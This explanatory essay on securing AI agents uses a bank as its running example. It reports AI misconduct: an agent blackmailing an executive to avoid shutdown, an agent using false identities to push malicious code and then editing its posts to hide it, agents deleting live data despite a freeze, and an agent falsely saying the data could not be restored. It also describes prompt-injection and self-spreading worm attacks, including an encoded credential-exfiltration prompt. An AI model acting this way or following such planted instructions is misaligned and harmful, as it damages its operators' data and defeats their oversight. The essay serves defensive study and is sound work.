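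The EchoLeak attack did not have to bypass Copilot's check on user permissions. That check would have kept the attacker out of files the employee could not open, but it did not protect the files the employee could open. Microsoft has stated that no attacker obtained customers' data this way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, so EchoLeak shows only that such a theft was possible.

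### When the user delivers the attack

The harmful instructions can also come from the agent's own user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted an emailed prompt into Claude Code, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably it worked once pasted, not how often employees fall for such emails.

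The prompt also had Claude encode the credentials before sending them, which would probably have defeated a filter that searches for their usual format. When the researchers later shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Anthropic's engineers conclude that only limits on the environment work in such a situation, which here means blocking the outgoing message or access to the credentials file. They are right about this case, mainly because the supposed set-up work needed neither the credentials nor a connection to a stranger's server, so the company could have removed both without losing anything. The bank's reference is different because the task requires access to the file and contact with the recipient, and a network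 rule cannot distinguish a proper letter from an improper one.

A company could also train its model to question any request to send credentials to an unfamiliar address, whoever makes it. This training would sometimes fail, but it might have prevented some of the 24 thefts. The engineers recommend protections in both the model and its environment, starting with the environment.

### Secrets that no single record contains

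An agent can also reveal confidential information by combining facts that are harmless separately. Suppose the bank has a fourth silo for finance, which shows the annual payroll of a small team falling from 500,000 to 410,000. If the staff records show that one person left the team in between, an agent with access to both silos could infer that this person earned about 90,000.

```
payroll before                  500,000
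payroll after                   410,000
difference                       90,000
number of people who left             1
salary of the person who left    90,000
```

The calculation is exact only if nobody joined and nobody else's pay changed. If two people had left, the difference would give only the sum of their salaries, although either of them could subtract their own to learn the other's.

A manager could get these figures even if no agent has access to both silos. The finance agent can report the totals and the staff agent can report the departure without either breaking its rules, and the manager or the manager's own assistant can then do the subtraction.

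Labels help if the organisation has marked both the team's payroll and the name of the employee who left as restricted. A program that reads both would then produce a result with the label {finance, staff}, which neither department's agent could receive. But a bank might well print the team's payroll in a budget presentation, and everybody in the office knows who has left. Both facts would then be public. The departed employee's salary, calculated from them, would also be treated as public despite being confidential, because the label rules cannot add a restriction that neither source had.

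The bank could publish totals only for large teams, or it could round them. Rounded to the nearest 50,000, the two totals become 500,000 and 400,000, so the salary could be anything from 50,000 to 150,000. Rounding protects the person who left but makes the figures less useful for managing a budget. The bank also has to anticipate which facts people might combine. An employee could always have done this subtraction for one colleague, but an agent that reads every budget and every leaving notice could do it across the whole company.

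### Destruction inside a silo

The argument about leaks also applies to changes. If a task requires permission to edit or delete records, the rules that permit the task also permit wrong edits and deletions.

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted a live database with entries on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent evidently could still make them. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried this and recovered the data.

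Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Partitioning the databases suits this case because an agent still building an application rarely needs the live data.

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). A partition would not have helped, because Claude had permission to access the files. Baude recovered them only because Dropbox, the storage service, had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

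Cross also describes how, in September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, leaving little time for anyone watching to step in. It had been told to change only a test copy, but it misread where the copy ended because of a Windows directory junction, a folder that links to another folder. A sandbox that followed links before checking permissions should have prevented the deletion.

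An AI agent reportedly deleted a season of a Swedish reality show. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster postponed the premiere, and TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the loss at "hundreds of days" of work.

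PocketOS was luckier because its cloud host, Railway, recovered the data an AI agent had deleted, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported. PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the token the agent found was meant for managing web domains but could also delete the company's data and backups. Railway already let customers reverse deletions made through its website by waiting 48 hours before erasing a storage volume, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog. The delay did not cover deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, so the agent's command took effect at once. Railway then extended the delay to the API, according to Tom's Hardware.

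Many services have also assumed that people need protection from careless clicks, while programs do what their authors intended. An AI agent can make the kinds of mistakes a person makes, even though it uses the interface designed for programs.

A delay protects only against deletions that somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a folder on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay runs out on Sunday evening, before the office reopens. Wrong edits can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose the staff agent miscalculates leave balances and the bank keeps backups for 30 days. If an employee complains on day 45, every remaining backup contains the error.

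The bank could let agents add new versions of a record but never remove old ones. It could then undo most destructive mistakes and lose only time, though it would need more storage. Some records must be permanently deleted, for instance when a former customer has a legal right to erasure, so a person or a separate system would need to keep the power to delete.

### Counting incidents without attackers

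In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for the data security company Cyera, tried to establish how often agents cause harm on their own. They collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, the press and online developer discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, and in 188 of them an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker.

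| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or destroyed code | 65 |
| Weak access control, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical operations | 30 |
| Data silently corrupted or invented | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial losses | 19 |

These figures add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one type, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference.

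Several of their examples raise doubts about how they sorted the cases. They describe the exposure of customer records at Sears Home Services as a leak by an AI chatbot, but also attribute it to a publicly accessible database, which is an ordinary configuration mistake. They state that PocketOS lost some data permanently, but Railway had restored it a month before they wrote this. They also count three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill, but these seem more likely to be three versions of one story. Some other cases are users' complaints on GitHub, which may be true but which nobody seems to have checked.

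Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a steep rise starting in December. Companies were adopting coding agents quickly at the time, so the number of incidents could have risen even if each agent was becoming safer. Nobody knows how many agents were running, so the collection cannot provide a failure rate.

The count also probably understates leaks. Deletions outnumber exposures by about three to one, but a missing database is hard to overlook, whereas a company may never notice a leak or may decide not to publicise it. Halamish and Tokarev make this point themselves. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in a large total. Even if half the 188 cases were duplicates or misclassified, more than 90 would remain in which nobody had attacked the system.

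### Models that misuse their access deliberately

Most of these incidents look like mistakes. Researchers have also tested whether a model will knowingly use legitimate access against the organisation that granted it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals and had them work as email agents at invented companies. In one scenario, the agent learned from the company's email that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

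At every step, the agent used access it was meant to have, reading and sending email as its job required. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and the researchers knew of no such case outside experiments. The models are also long out of date.

Evidence about newer models came from an accident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated network. AISI had given the models open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

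In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

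The two OpenAI actions came from a single run, so such actions occurred in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, compared with nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%). This is weak evidence for comparing the models because most of the actions belonged to one connected series, and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, to a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within the rules. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it can't estimate how likely such behaviour would be in ordinary use, where the filters are on. An agent that answers questions about leave has much less reason to look for a way around its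 limits.

The agents used a network connection that AISI had opened on purpose, and none broke out of the sandbox. A list of approved addresses might not have helped, because it would probably have included GitHub, where programmers often download tools. A rule that allowed downloads from GitHub but not posts would have blocked the false identities and the malicious code. AISI is now adding more detailed network controls to these tests, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run.

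The maintainer's refusal is better evidence for human approval than the record of Claude Code's users. The maintainer was an expert reviewing one proposed change to a familiar project, and had good reason to be suspicious of strangers. AISI still considers the margin of safety narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on somebody being alert.

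## Tracking data after an agent has read it

The bank's access rules let the staff agent read an employee's file and send a letter to another company, but nothing records that the letter came from the file. Information-flow control adds that record by labelling every piece of data and anything made from it. Software then compares labels before data goes anywhere. The idea is about fifty years old, and researchers have recently adapted it to AI agents.

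### Labels that combine

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice is a set of labels with an order, in which any two labels have a lowest label that is at least as high as both. This is called their join. With ⊑ for "may flow to" and ⊔ for the join, the rules are:

```
data may move from x to y     only if  label(x) ⊑ label(y)
data made from x and y        gets     label(x) ⊔ label(y)
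```

Bell-LaPadula gives a whole program one label. Denning's rules can also apply to each value inside a program, so two results of the same program can have different labels.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to agents in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Each label marks data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a text made from both. The text is untrusted if either document is.

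The simplest version gives the agent's whole context one label, C:

```
at the start                   C = label of the user's request
after reading data d           C = C ⊔ label(d)
before sending a message       allow only if readers(C) includes every recipient
before a consequential action  allow only if C is trusted
```

The organisation decides which actions count as consequential. Payments and changes to records usually would.

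Suppose a personnel officer asks the staff agent to handle a reference for employee 4417. The bank's labels let the officer and 4417's manager read that employee's file. Employee 4418 has a different manager.

| Agent's action | Result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the officer's request | Allowed | Trusted, anyone may read |
| Reads 4417's file | Allowed | Trusted, officer and 4417's manager |
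| Emails a summary to 4417's manager | Allowed | No change |
| Emails a letter to the new employer | Blocked | No change |
| Reads 4418's file | Allowed | Trusted, officer only |
| Emails 4417's leave dates to 4417's manager | Blocked | No change |
| Reads the new employer's email | Allowed | Untrusted, officer only |
| Corrects 4417's leave balance | Blocked | No change |

The first block stops both the reference and any leak of the illness, as Bell-LaPadula's write rule would. The second block is a false alarm, because the leave dates came only from 4417's file, although the agent had since read 4418's. The third block would happen whether or not the new employer's email contained hidden instructions.

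Each read can only keep the label as it is or make it stricter, so an agent can never clear a block by reading more. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* for their own system, which uses similar labels. As long as the agent reads only what the officer may read, the officer stays on the list of readers and the agent can always answer the officer, but after a morning of varied work it may not be able to do anything else.

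Some tools read and send data in a single call. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test cases, a tool fetches a confidential legal file and emails it to an outside lawyer. The agent's context contains no confidential data yet when it calls the tool, so checking C alone would allow the call. APPA therefore adds the label it expects the tool's result to have before it checks the call.

### Noninterference

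Noninterference is a stricter standard for judging what a method such as labelling achieves. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. The second group would therefore see the same thing if the first group's commands were removed from the sequence given to the system.

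```
what the second group sees after w  =  what it sees after purge(w)
```

For an agent that reads stored records, a later version of the definition is more convenient:

```
if    datasets d1 and d2 differ only in their staff records
then  what outsiders see after a run on d1
        =  what outsiders see after a run on d2
```

Checking the content of each message doesn't guarantee that outsiders learn nothing from the data an agent has read. Suppose a bank's agent has a tool that publishes a ready-made vacancy notice and takes no input. The agent uses it only when a staff file shows that somebody has resigned. The notice contains nothing from the file, so there is no labelled content to check, but outsiders can infer the resignation.

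Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference because it would in effect forbid any outwardly visible action after the agent first reads confidential data. They designed FIDES for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that goes into a message but not what an observer can work out from the agent's choice of actions.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, goes further in this case because it writes a complete plan before using any tool. The plan shows that the decision to publish depends on a staff file, so SPA's checker gives the publishing step the file's label too. The checker would reject the plan if the publishing tool were not allowed to receive staff data.

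### Reading in a separate context

An agent can avoid some of this build-up by not reading the data. When a tool returns something that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, so it can, for example, forward three emails to a colleague without reading them.

But many tasks depend on the content. The new employer's email might ask the bank to confirm employment dates or to write a full reference, and the agent has to know which. FIDES then uses a second model that has no tools, a division of labour that Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. At the bank it could work as follows:

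1. The harness stores the email in a variable.
2. The main model asks the second model to choose between "dates only", "full reference" and "neither".
3. The second model reads the email and answers.
4. The harness checks that the answer is one of the three and passes it on.

The second model can only choose one of three answers, so text hidden in the email can make it choose wrongly but cannot add a request for the employee's salary. The main model's context can stay trusted if the bank's policy accepts such an answer from an untrusted source.

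APPA gets a similar result without a permanent second model. The agent opens a temporary branch, which starts with a copy of the main context and its label. The branch can read any data, and its label becomes as restrictive as that data requires. The branch can return yes-or-no values, numbers within a set range and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. APPA then discards the branch, and the main context keeps its old label.

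An answer can pass a check of its form and still be false or contain confidential information. Kravchenko and colleagues insist that somebody must decide beforehand which answers may return with a less restrictive label than the data they came from, which for confidential data means deciding what to declassify.

### The price of an answer

The number of possible answers limits how much information such a release can reveal. An answer with k possible values reveals at most log2(k) bits, and n such answers reveal at most n × log2(k) bits.

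```
1 yes-or-no answer      2 possible results            1 bit
20 yes-or-no answers    2^20 = 1,048,576 results     20 bits
```

Someone who can choose the questions needs only 20 yes-or-no answers to find the one person among 1,048,576 who has made a complaint. They first ask whether the complainant's number is in the lower half of the list. The answer leaves 524,288 people, and each further answer halves the list again. Finding one person takes only 15 answers in the bank's 30,000 staff records and 21 in its 2,000,000 retail records.

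A short form can release as much information as a long series of yes-or-no questions. A form with a date in a given year, a choice of three categories and a number from 0 to 999 has 365 × 3 × 1,000 = 1,095,000 possible results, slightly more than 20 yes-or-no answers can produce. Refusing to answer also carries information. If each reply can be yes, no or nothing, 13 replies are enough to find any item in the list of 1,048,576.

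FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no value where it would reject free text. However, joining a label with itself gives the same label, so twenty yes-or-no answers have the same label as one, and the system needs a separate counter to track how many have been given. With a limit of five, the answers could narrow the bank's staff to about 938 people at best. The counter has to cover everyone who might share answers, and it must not reset daily.

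Counting bits also doesn't measure how sensitive each bit is. The question "Has employee 4417 had a long illness?" can be answered in one bit, which reveals the whole secret. A limit on the number of bits therefore does little to protect a single fact, as with Lampson's slow covert channels.

### Comparing four systems

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly than FIDES does. One model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and can check both before every tool call. Text hidden in the untrusted data may change a value or affect which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a step.

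*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the Dual LLM pattern. FIDES chooses each step as it runs, whereas CaMeL and SPA fix their steps in advance. APPA lets an ordinary agent choose its own steps. When it blocks a call, it lists ways the agent can proceed, such as getting approval for that one call, running a redaction tool or completing a missing earlier step.

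| System | What it labels | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Each value, with its origin and permitted recipients | The user's request, tool descriptions, the interpreter and its policies |
| FIDES | Messages, tool results and stored variables | The user's request, the agent's set-up, labels and policies |
| SPA | Each value in the plan and each saved result | The user's request, labels and a policy for each tool |
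| APPA | The context as a whole, alongside a log of completed actions | The checking software, tool descriptions, and approved release and redaction rules |

The published results come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be ranked against each other. In the next table, each pair of figures shows the result for an agent without the protection, then with it.

| System | Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
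|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% → 0.2% | See AssetOpsBench |
| CaMeL | AssetOpsBench | Not tested | Down 21.6 points |
| FIDES | AgentDojo | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% |
| APPA | AgentThreatBench | 12–67% → 0% | 83–98% → 64–77% |
| APPA | Bench-Corp | 30–38% → 0% | 88–93% → 87–91% |

The CaMeL figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), in which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran CaMeL on teams of agents with five different models. They switched off the rules about who may receive data, so the attack figures show only whether outsiders could change an agent's plan. Every attack that still worked relied on one agent passing untrusted text to another as an instruction.

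*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, performance fell by an average of 21.6 points. The fall was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better models may lose less performance.

The FIDES percentages are simple averages over AgentDojo's four simulated environments, using OpenAI's old GPT-4o. An ordinary agent with the same checks but no hidden variables completed only 42% of tasks. The variables and the second model therefore recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points.

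In SPA, the agent plans before it reads anything hostile, so only four of 949 attacks succeeded even without the label checks. Those four resulted in three unauthorised transfers and one changed password. The checks stopped all four, but they also rejected about 53% of the runs.

Blocking every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark is now weak evidence that a defence works, because some recent models resist its attacks without one. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence added. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna also resisted every attack in 160 unprotected runs, so they left AgentDojo out of their evaluation. Attacks adapted to a particular model would probably succeed more often than the benchmark's fixed ones.

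APPA has the best figures in the table, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote Bench-Corp themselves to exercise APPA's features. They also ran two configurations of FIDES on it, which completed 36 to 46% of tasks and let 26 to 35% of attacks succeed. Those configurations lacked many of the rules that the scenarios test, such as sending something only once, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well FIDES works. No attacks succeeded against APPA in 1,320 runs, but those runs covered only 44 different tasks.

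With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of Bench-Corp's tasks. This fell to 56.5% without the temporary branches and to 35% without the suggested ways forward. No attacks succeeded against any of these versions, so the branches and suggestions affected usefulness but not security.

Neither the SPA paper nor the APPA paper reports the overhead of running its system, but all four systems need preparation. CaMeL's first model has to write code for results it has not seen, so somebody must document exactly what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues regard this as a modest job that a company does once. Writing labels and policies for every tool a bank uses would presumably take longer.

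### Can a model judge its own disclosures?

Telling the agent what is confidential and letting it decide what to share would be much easier than tracking the data. Shim, Karim and colleagues tested this approach in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026). One defence they examined was a detailed prompt from an earlier project, SPR, which requires the agent to check who is asking for information, seek consent from the person the information concerns, and wait for a reply. Against SPR's own attacks, which used false urgency and impersonation, the agent leaked at most 3.0% of sensitive items.

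In the study's main example, an assistant acting for Jane knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants to find it out. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that contain no hidden instructions:

- Emily shares a page for joint notes about Mark, with a blank section for Jane to fill in.
- Emily shares a page of true and false statements about Mark and asks Jane to delete the wrong ones. The statements that remain are true.
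- Emily asks by email for the single word "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

| Attack | Items leaked with the SPR prompt | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false statements | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The prompt's checks begin only when the agent recognises a request for information, and these requests look like ordinary office work. The agent leaked less under all three attacks when it used an earlier, simpler SPR prompt. The extra rules had helped it resist the attacks their designers knew about but made it more vulnerable to new ones.

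The second attack resembles the bank's vacancy notice, because the assistant never writes anything confidential. Emily learns the truth from which entries it deletes.

Shim and colleagues' alternative is FlowSeal, which uses ordinary code to log which protected records the agent has read and to intercept every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not Emily's messages, and returns "safe" or "blocked".

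So FlowSeal still relies on a model's judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced the second model with a rule that allowed everything, the leak rate for the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. With a rule that blocked everything, the leak rate was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. The results are therefore evidence against letting a model judge disclosures in the middle of a conversation that an attacker controls, though a model that had one narrow question to answer and saw little hostile text did well.

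FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, which asked for general help rather than protected information. This was close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence. In another test, the person concerned was ready to consent and sharing was the right outcome. FlowSeal shared the information in only 32.7% of these cases, compared with 61 to 86% for the prompt-based defences. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. Such a low rate would matter to a bank, since much of its work consists of authorised disclosures.

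The cost per run rose from $0.092 to $0.109, and response times rose by 37%. The agents used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind today's leading models. Stronger models might recognise more of these tricks.

Shim and colleagues also argue that FIDES would be vulnerable to their attacks because its model enforces the policies, but they did not test it. According to Costa and colleagues, code checks each tool call. With correct labels, FIDES should refuse to write anything to Emily's page after reading Mark's record. It would also refuse harmless notes, a problem that FlowSeal's second model is meant to reduce.

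### Wrong labels and permitted mistakes

All these systems depend on correct labels, as Zhou and Zhang point out in their survey. In their experiment, Costa and colleagues had the unusual advantage of knowing every field that AgentDojo's attackers could write to, and they marked all of those fields as untrusted. A bank doesn't know every field an attacker could write to, and if it trusts the subject lines of incoming emails, an attacker can put instructions there. Copying data can also remove its protection. If an officer copies a salary onto an internal page that anyone may read, the salary takes the page's label and is no longer restricted.

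APPA can leave data without a label until a sensitive action needs one. An approved program then assigns the label, and if it cannot, the action fails. This makes it easier to introduce labels gradually, but a program that assigns a label that is too loose will let data out.

Release rules can be wrong too. A rule that lets yes-or-no answers leave the staff silo can reveal too much if somebody asks 15 questions. Costa and colleagues suggest allowing exceptions only while the context is trusted, so that an outsider's text cannot trigger a release. APPA ties each approval to the exact content and recipient of one call and cancels it after use. Both methods control how a release happens, but neither checks whether the person who approved it made a sensible decision.

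Data can also still leak through covert channels. Neither FIDES nor APPA guarantees protection against signals sent through the timing of actions, and FIDES does not cover signals sent through the size of network packets.

Other mistakes break no flow rule. An email can instruct the second model to produce an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver that summary with a correct label. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because outsiders can write them. The model then decided from the amount alone that a payment was suspicious, and changed the password. FIDES correctly allowed the change because the agent had seen only trusted data, even though the agent had little reason to suspect the payment.

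In the case of the reference letter, information-flow control blocks an email that might otherwise have leaked data silently, and the system asks the officer a question. The officer still has to notice the sentence about the illness.

### Use in products

Microsoft has made FIDES's methods available to other developers through Agent Framework, its open-source library for building agents. The library has documented functions for tracking labels, checking them before data leaves, hiding variables and using a second model. Kravchenko and colleagues built their two FIDES configurations from these functions. We can't tell from the functions being in the library how many companies have switched them on.

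Companies already use a simpler method, the label rule in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which controls what goes into the assistant instead of tracking what comes out.

Nearly all the results for the research systems come from simulated workplaces, but Shim and colleagues ran one small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts filled with invented information. Under the attack that prompts an agent to delete false statements, a defence called PrivacyChecker leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items and FlowSeal leaked none. PrivacyChecker gets advice from a model but does not block an agent that ignores it.

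A bank trying this could start with the tools that send data out, such as email and file sharing, and label its records as those tools need them. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to be introduced gradually in this way. Until the bank has labelled most of its records, many harmless messages would fail the check, and the officer would have to approve them by hand.

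## Spread between agents and failures of a shared model

The bank's first estimate of the records at risk assumed that only one agent fails at a time. That assumption is wrong if a failing agent passes its fault to others through a message, a shared document or a note in memory, or if agents that never communicate fail together because they all run on the same external model. Partitions can do a lot to stop a fault from spreading between agents, but almost nothing about a fault in the shared model.

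### How a fault passes from one agent to another

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent that sorts customers' support tickets and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without closely checking what it is allowed to do, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on earlier permission decisions, so it can call account functions that should need a fresh check each time. It is poorly isolated from neighbouring agents, so the attacker moves on to those handling billing and refunds, reads customer data, and manipulates payments.

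Network segmentation would block a direct connection from the support agent to the billing system. But the support agent presumably has to send refund requests to the billing agent, so the organisation must leave at least one path open, and a compromised support agent can use it to send false requests. The billing agent therefore needs its own way to check each request, for example against the record of the original payment.

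A fault can also spread without an attacker. In another of the agencies' scenarios, agents in an overloaded system invent results, and agents further along accept them as true.

Anthropic's engineers describe a related problem when one agent delegates to another. A helper can read an untrusted web page and return only a few structured facts, which protects the main agent from the page's text. But if the main agent trusts those facts more than the page itself because they came from inside the system, whoever controls the page can influence the main agent more easily. The engineers also warn that an injection stored in memory or settings loads again each time the agent starts. Keeping each silo's memory separate limits which other agents can load it, but the affected agent can still pass it on in messages and documents.

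*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily an agent continues another's harmful work. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, such as a software release and a cloud recovery, each with one forbidden action. A version of the Qwen model with weakened refusals worked on each task until it was about to take that action. The researchers stopped it there and gave its work to another model as that second model's own recent history, with only the instruction "Continue".

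On ordinary tasks, the four models compared took a forbidden action in 0 to 5% of runs. After inheriting the unsafe work, they did so in 40 to 95%. Directly asking for the harmful action produced it 5 to 45 percentage points less often than the half-finished work did. Each model had only 20 runs of each type, so a single run accounts for 5%. The inherited work also looked more like the model's own history than a message from another agent would. The experiment covers only one handover, so it doesn't show whether the second agent would pass the unsafe behaviour on to a third.

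### The threshold for an outbreak

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes. The same calculation works for agents:

```
R = contacts × chance of passing the fault on

12 contacts × 0.15 = 1.8     the outbreak grows
 4 contacts × 0.15 = 0.6     the outbreak shrinks
```

With R at 1.8, one failing agent leads on average to 1.8 more, those lead to 3.2, and the tenth round alone would have about 357. With R at 0.6, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected total has a limit:

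```
1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ...  =  1 / (1 − 0.6)  =  2.5 agents
```

The total includes the agent that failed first. Reducing the chance from 15% to 5% while keeping all 12 contacts would have the same effect. An organisation should aim for an R well below the threshold of 1, because an R of 0.95 still gives an expected total of 20 failed agents.

The formula assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts and the same chance of passing the fault on, that each contact is independent of the others, and that the fault does not change as it spreads. It also assumes that nearly every contact reaches a healthy agent, which soon stops being true in a small organisation as the outbreak runs out of healthy agents. An agent that coordinates many others has far more contacts than average, so an outbreak that reaches it can grow faster than R suggests. R is also only an average. With 12 contacts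 per agent and a 15% chance of passing the fault on at each contact, about 23% of outbreaks would die out by chance, mostly because the first agent passed the fault to nobody.

Wu and colleagues count only the contacts an agent makes before somebody stops it, so they calculate the number from how often the agent hands something over and how long it stays in the unsafe state. An agent that makes three handovers an hour and runs for four hours has 12 contacts. Stopping it after 80 minutes reduces that to four and lowers R to 0.6, without changing the agent or its permissions.

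Shared channels give each agent many contacts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, notes that on a forum where every agent reads every post, each agent is in contact with all the others. At a 15% chance per contact, eight agents are enough to cross the threshold, since 7 × 0.15 is 1.05. In the study's own comparison, even the most resistant model would cross it with more than ten agents. A tenfold increase in the forum's size cancels out a tenfold improvement in resistance.

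For silos, the contacts between groups matter as much as those inside them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has a worked example with invented values for two groups of agents:

| | New cases among networked agents | New cases among more isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| One case among networked agents | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One case among more isolated agents | 0.55 | 0.45 |

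Each group is below the threshold on its own. Once they are linked, one case among the networked agents leads to 1.15 new cases in the first round, 1.26 in the second and 1.38 in the third. Growth settles at a factor of 1.092 per round, because each group keeps reinfecting the other. Two departments could therefore each test their own agents, find that faults die out, and still have an outbreak after somebody connects the two groups.

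A complete partition between the groups would restore the two separate figures, and a case among the networked agents would then affect four agents on average. The partition doesn't have to be complete, though, since halving both cross-group figures would lower the combined factor to about 0.88.

### Experiments with self-spreading prompts

The earliest demonstrations date from 2024. As *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) recounts, Morris II showed that a prompt could copy itself from one AI application to another, and Prompt Infection showed the same for agents that message each other. Morris II used email assistants that automatically indexed incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages.

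More recent experiments use real agent software. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that keeps its settings and memory between sessions. They ran 2,250 trials in a closed test network, using models from five developers. They counted a trial as successful only if the agent stored the malicious instructions, acted on them after a restart and passed them on. This happened in 63% of trials, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Some chains reached five agents, the longest the researchers tested.

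Chains averaged more than four agents when agents passed on a link or a file, which stays the same at each step. They averaged only three when each agent had to restate the instructions in its own words, because the wording became vaguer and less authoritative each time.

If each agent has five contacts, these success rates give an R of 4.2 for the most compliant model and 2.0 for the most resistant. Zhang and colleagues assumed the number of contacts, so the values of R are illustrative. They may also be too low, because Kimi-K2.5 often refused to carry out the harmful part but still passed the instructions on. It passed them on in 55% of trials, which would make its R 2.75.

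The researchers tried several defences on four of the models. Written warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the overall success rate from 65% to between 55% and 37%, depending on how specific they were. With five contacts, the rate would have to fall below 20% for an outbreak to die out. Technical limits had quite different effects:

| Protection | Stored the instructions | Acted on them | Passed them on |
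|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on which commands the agent may run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox for all tools | 0% | 0% | 0% |

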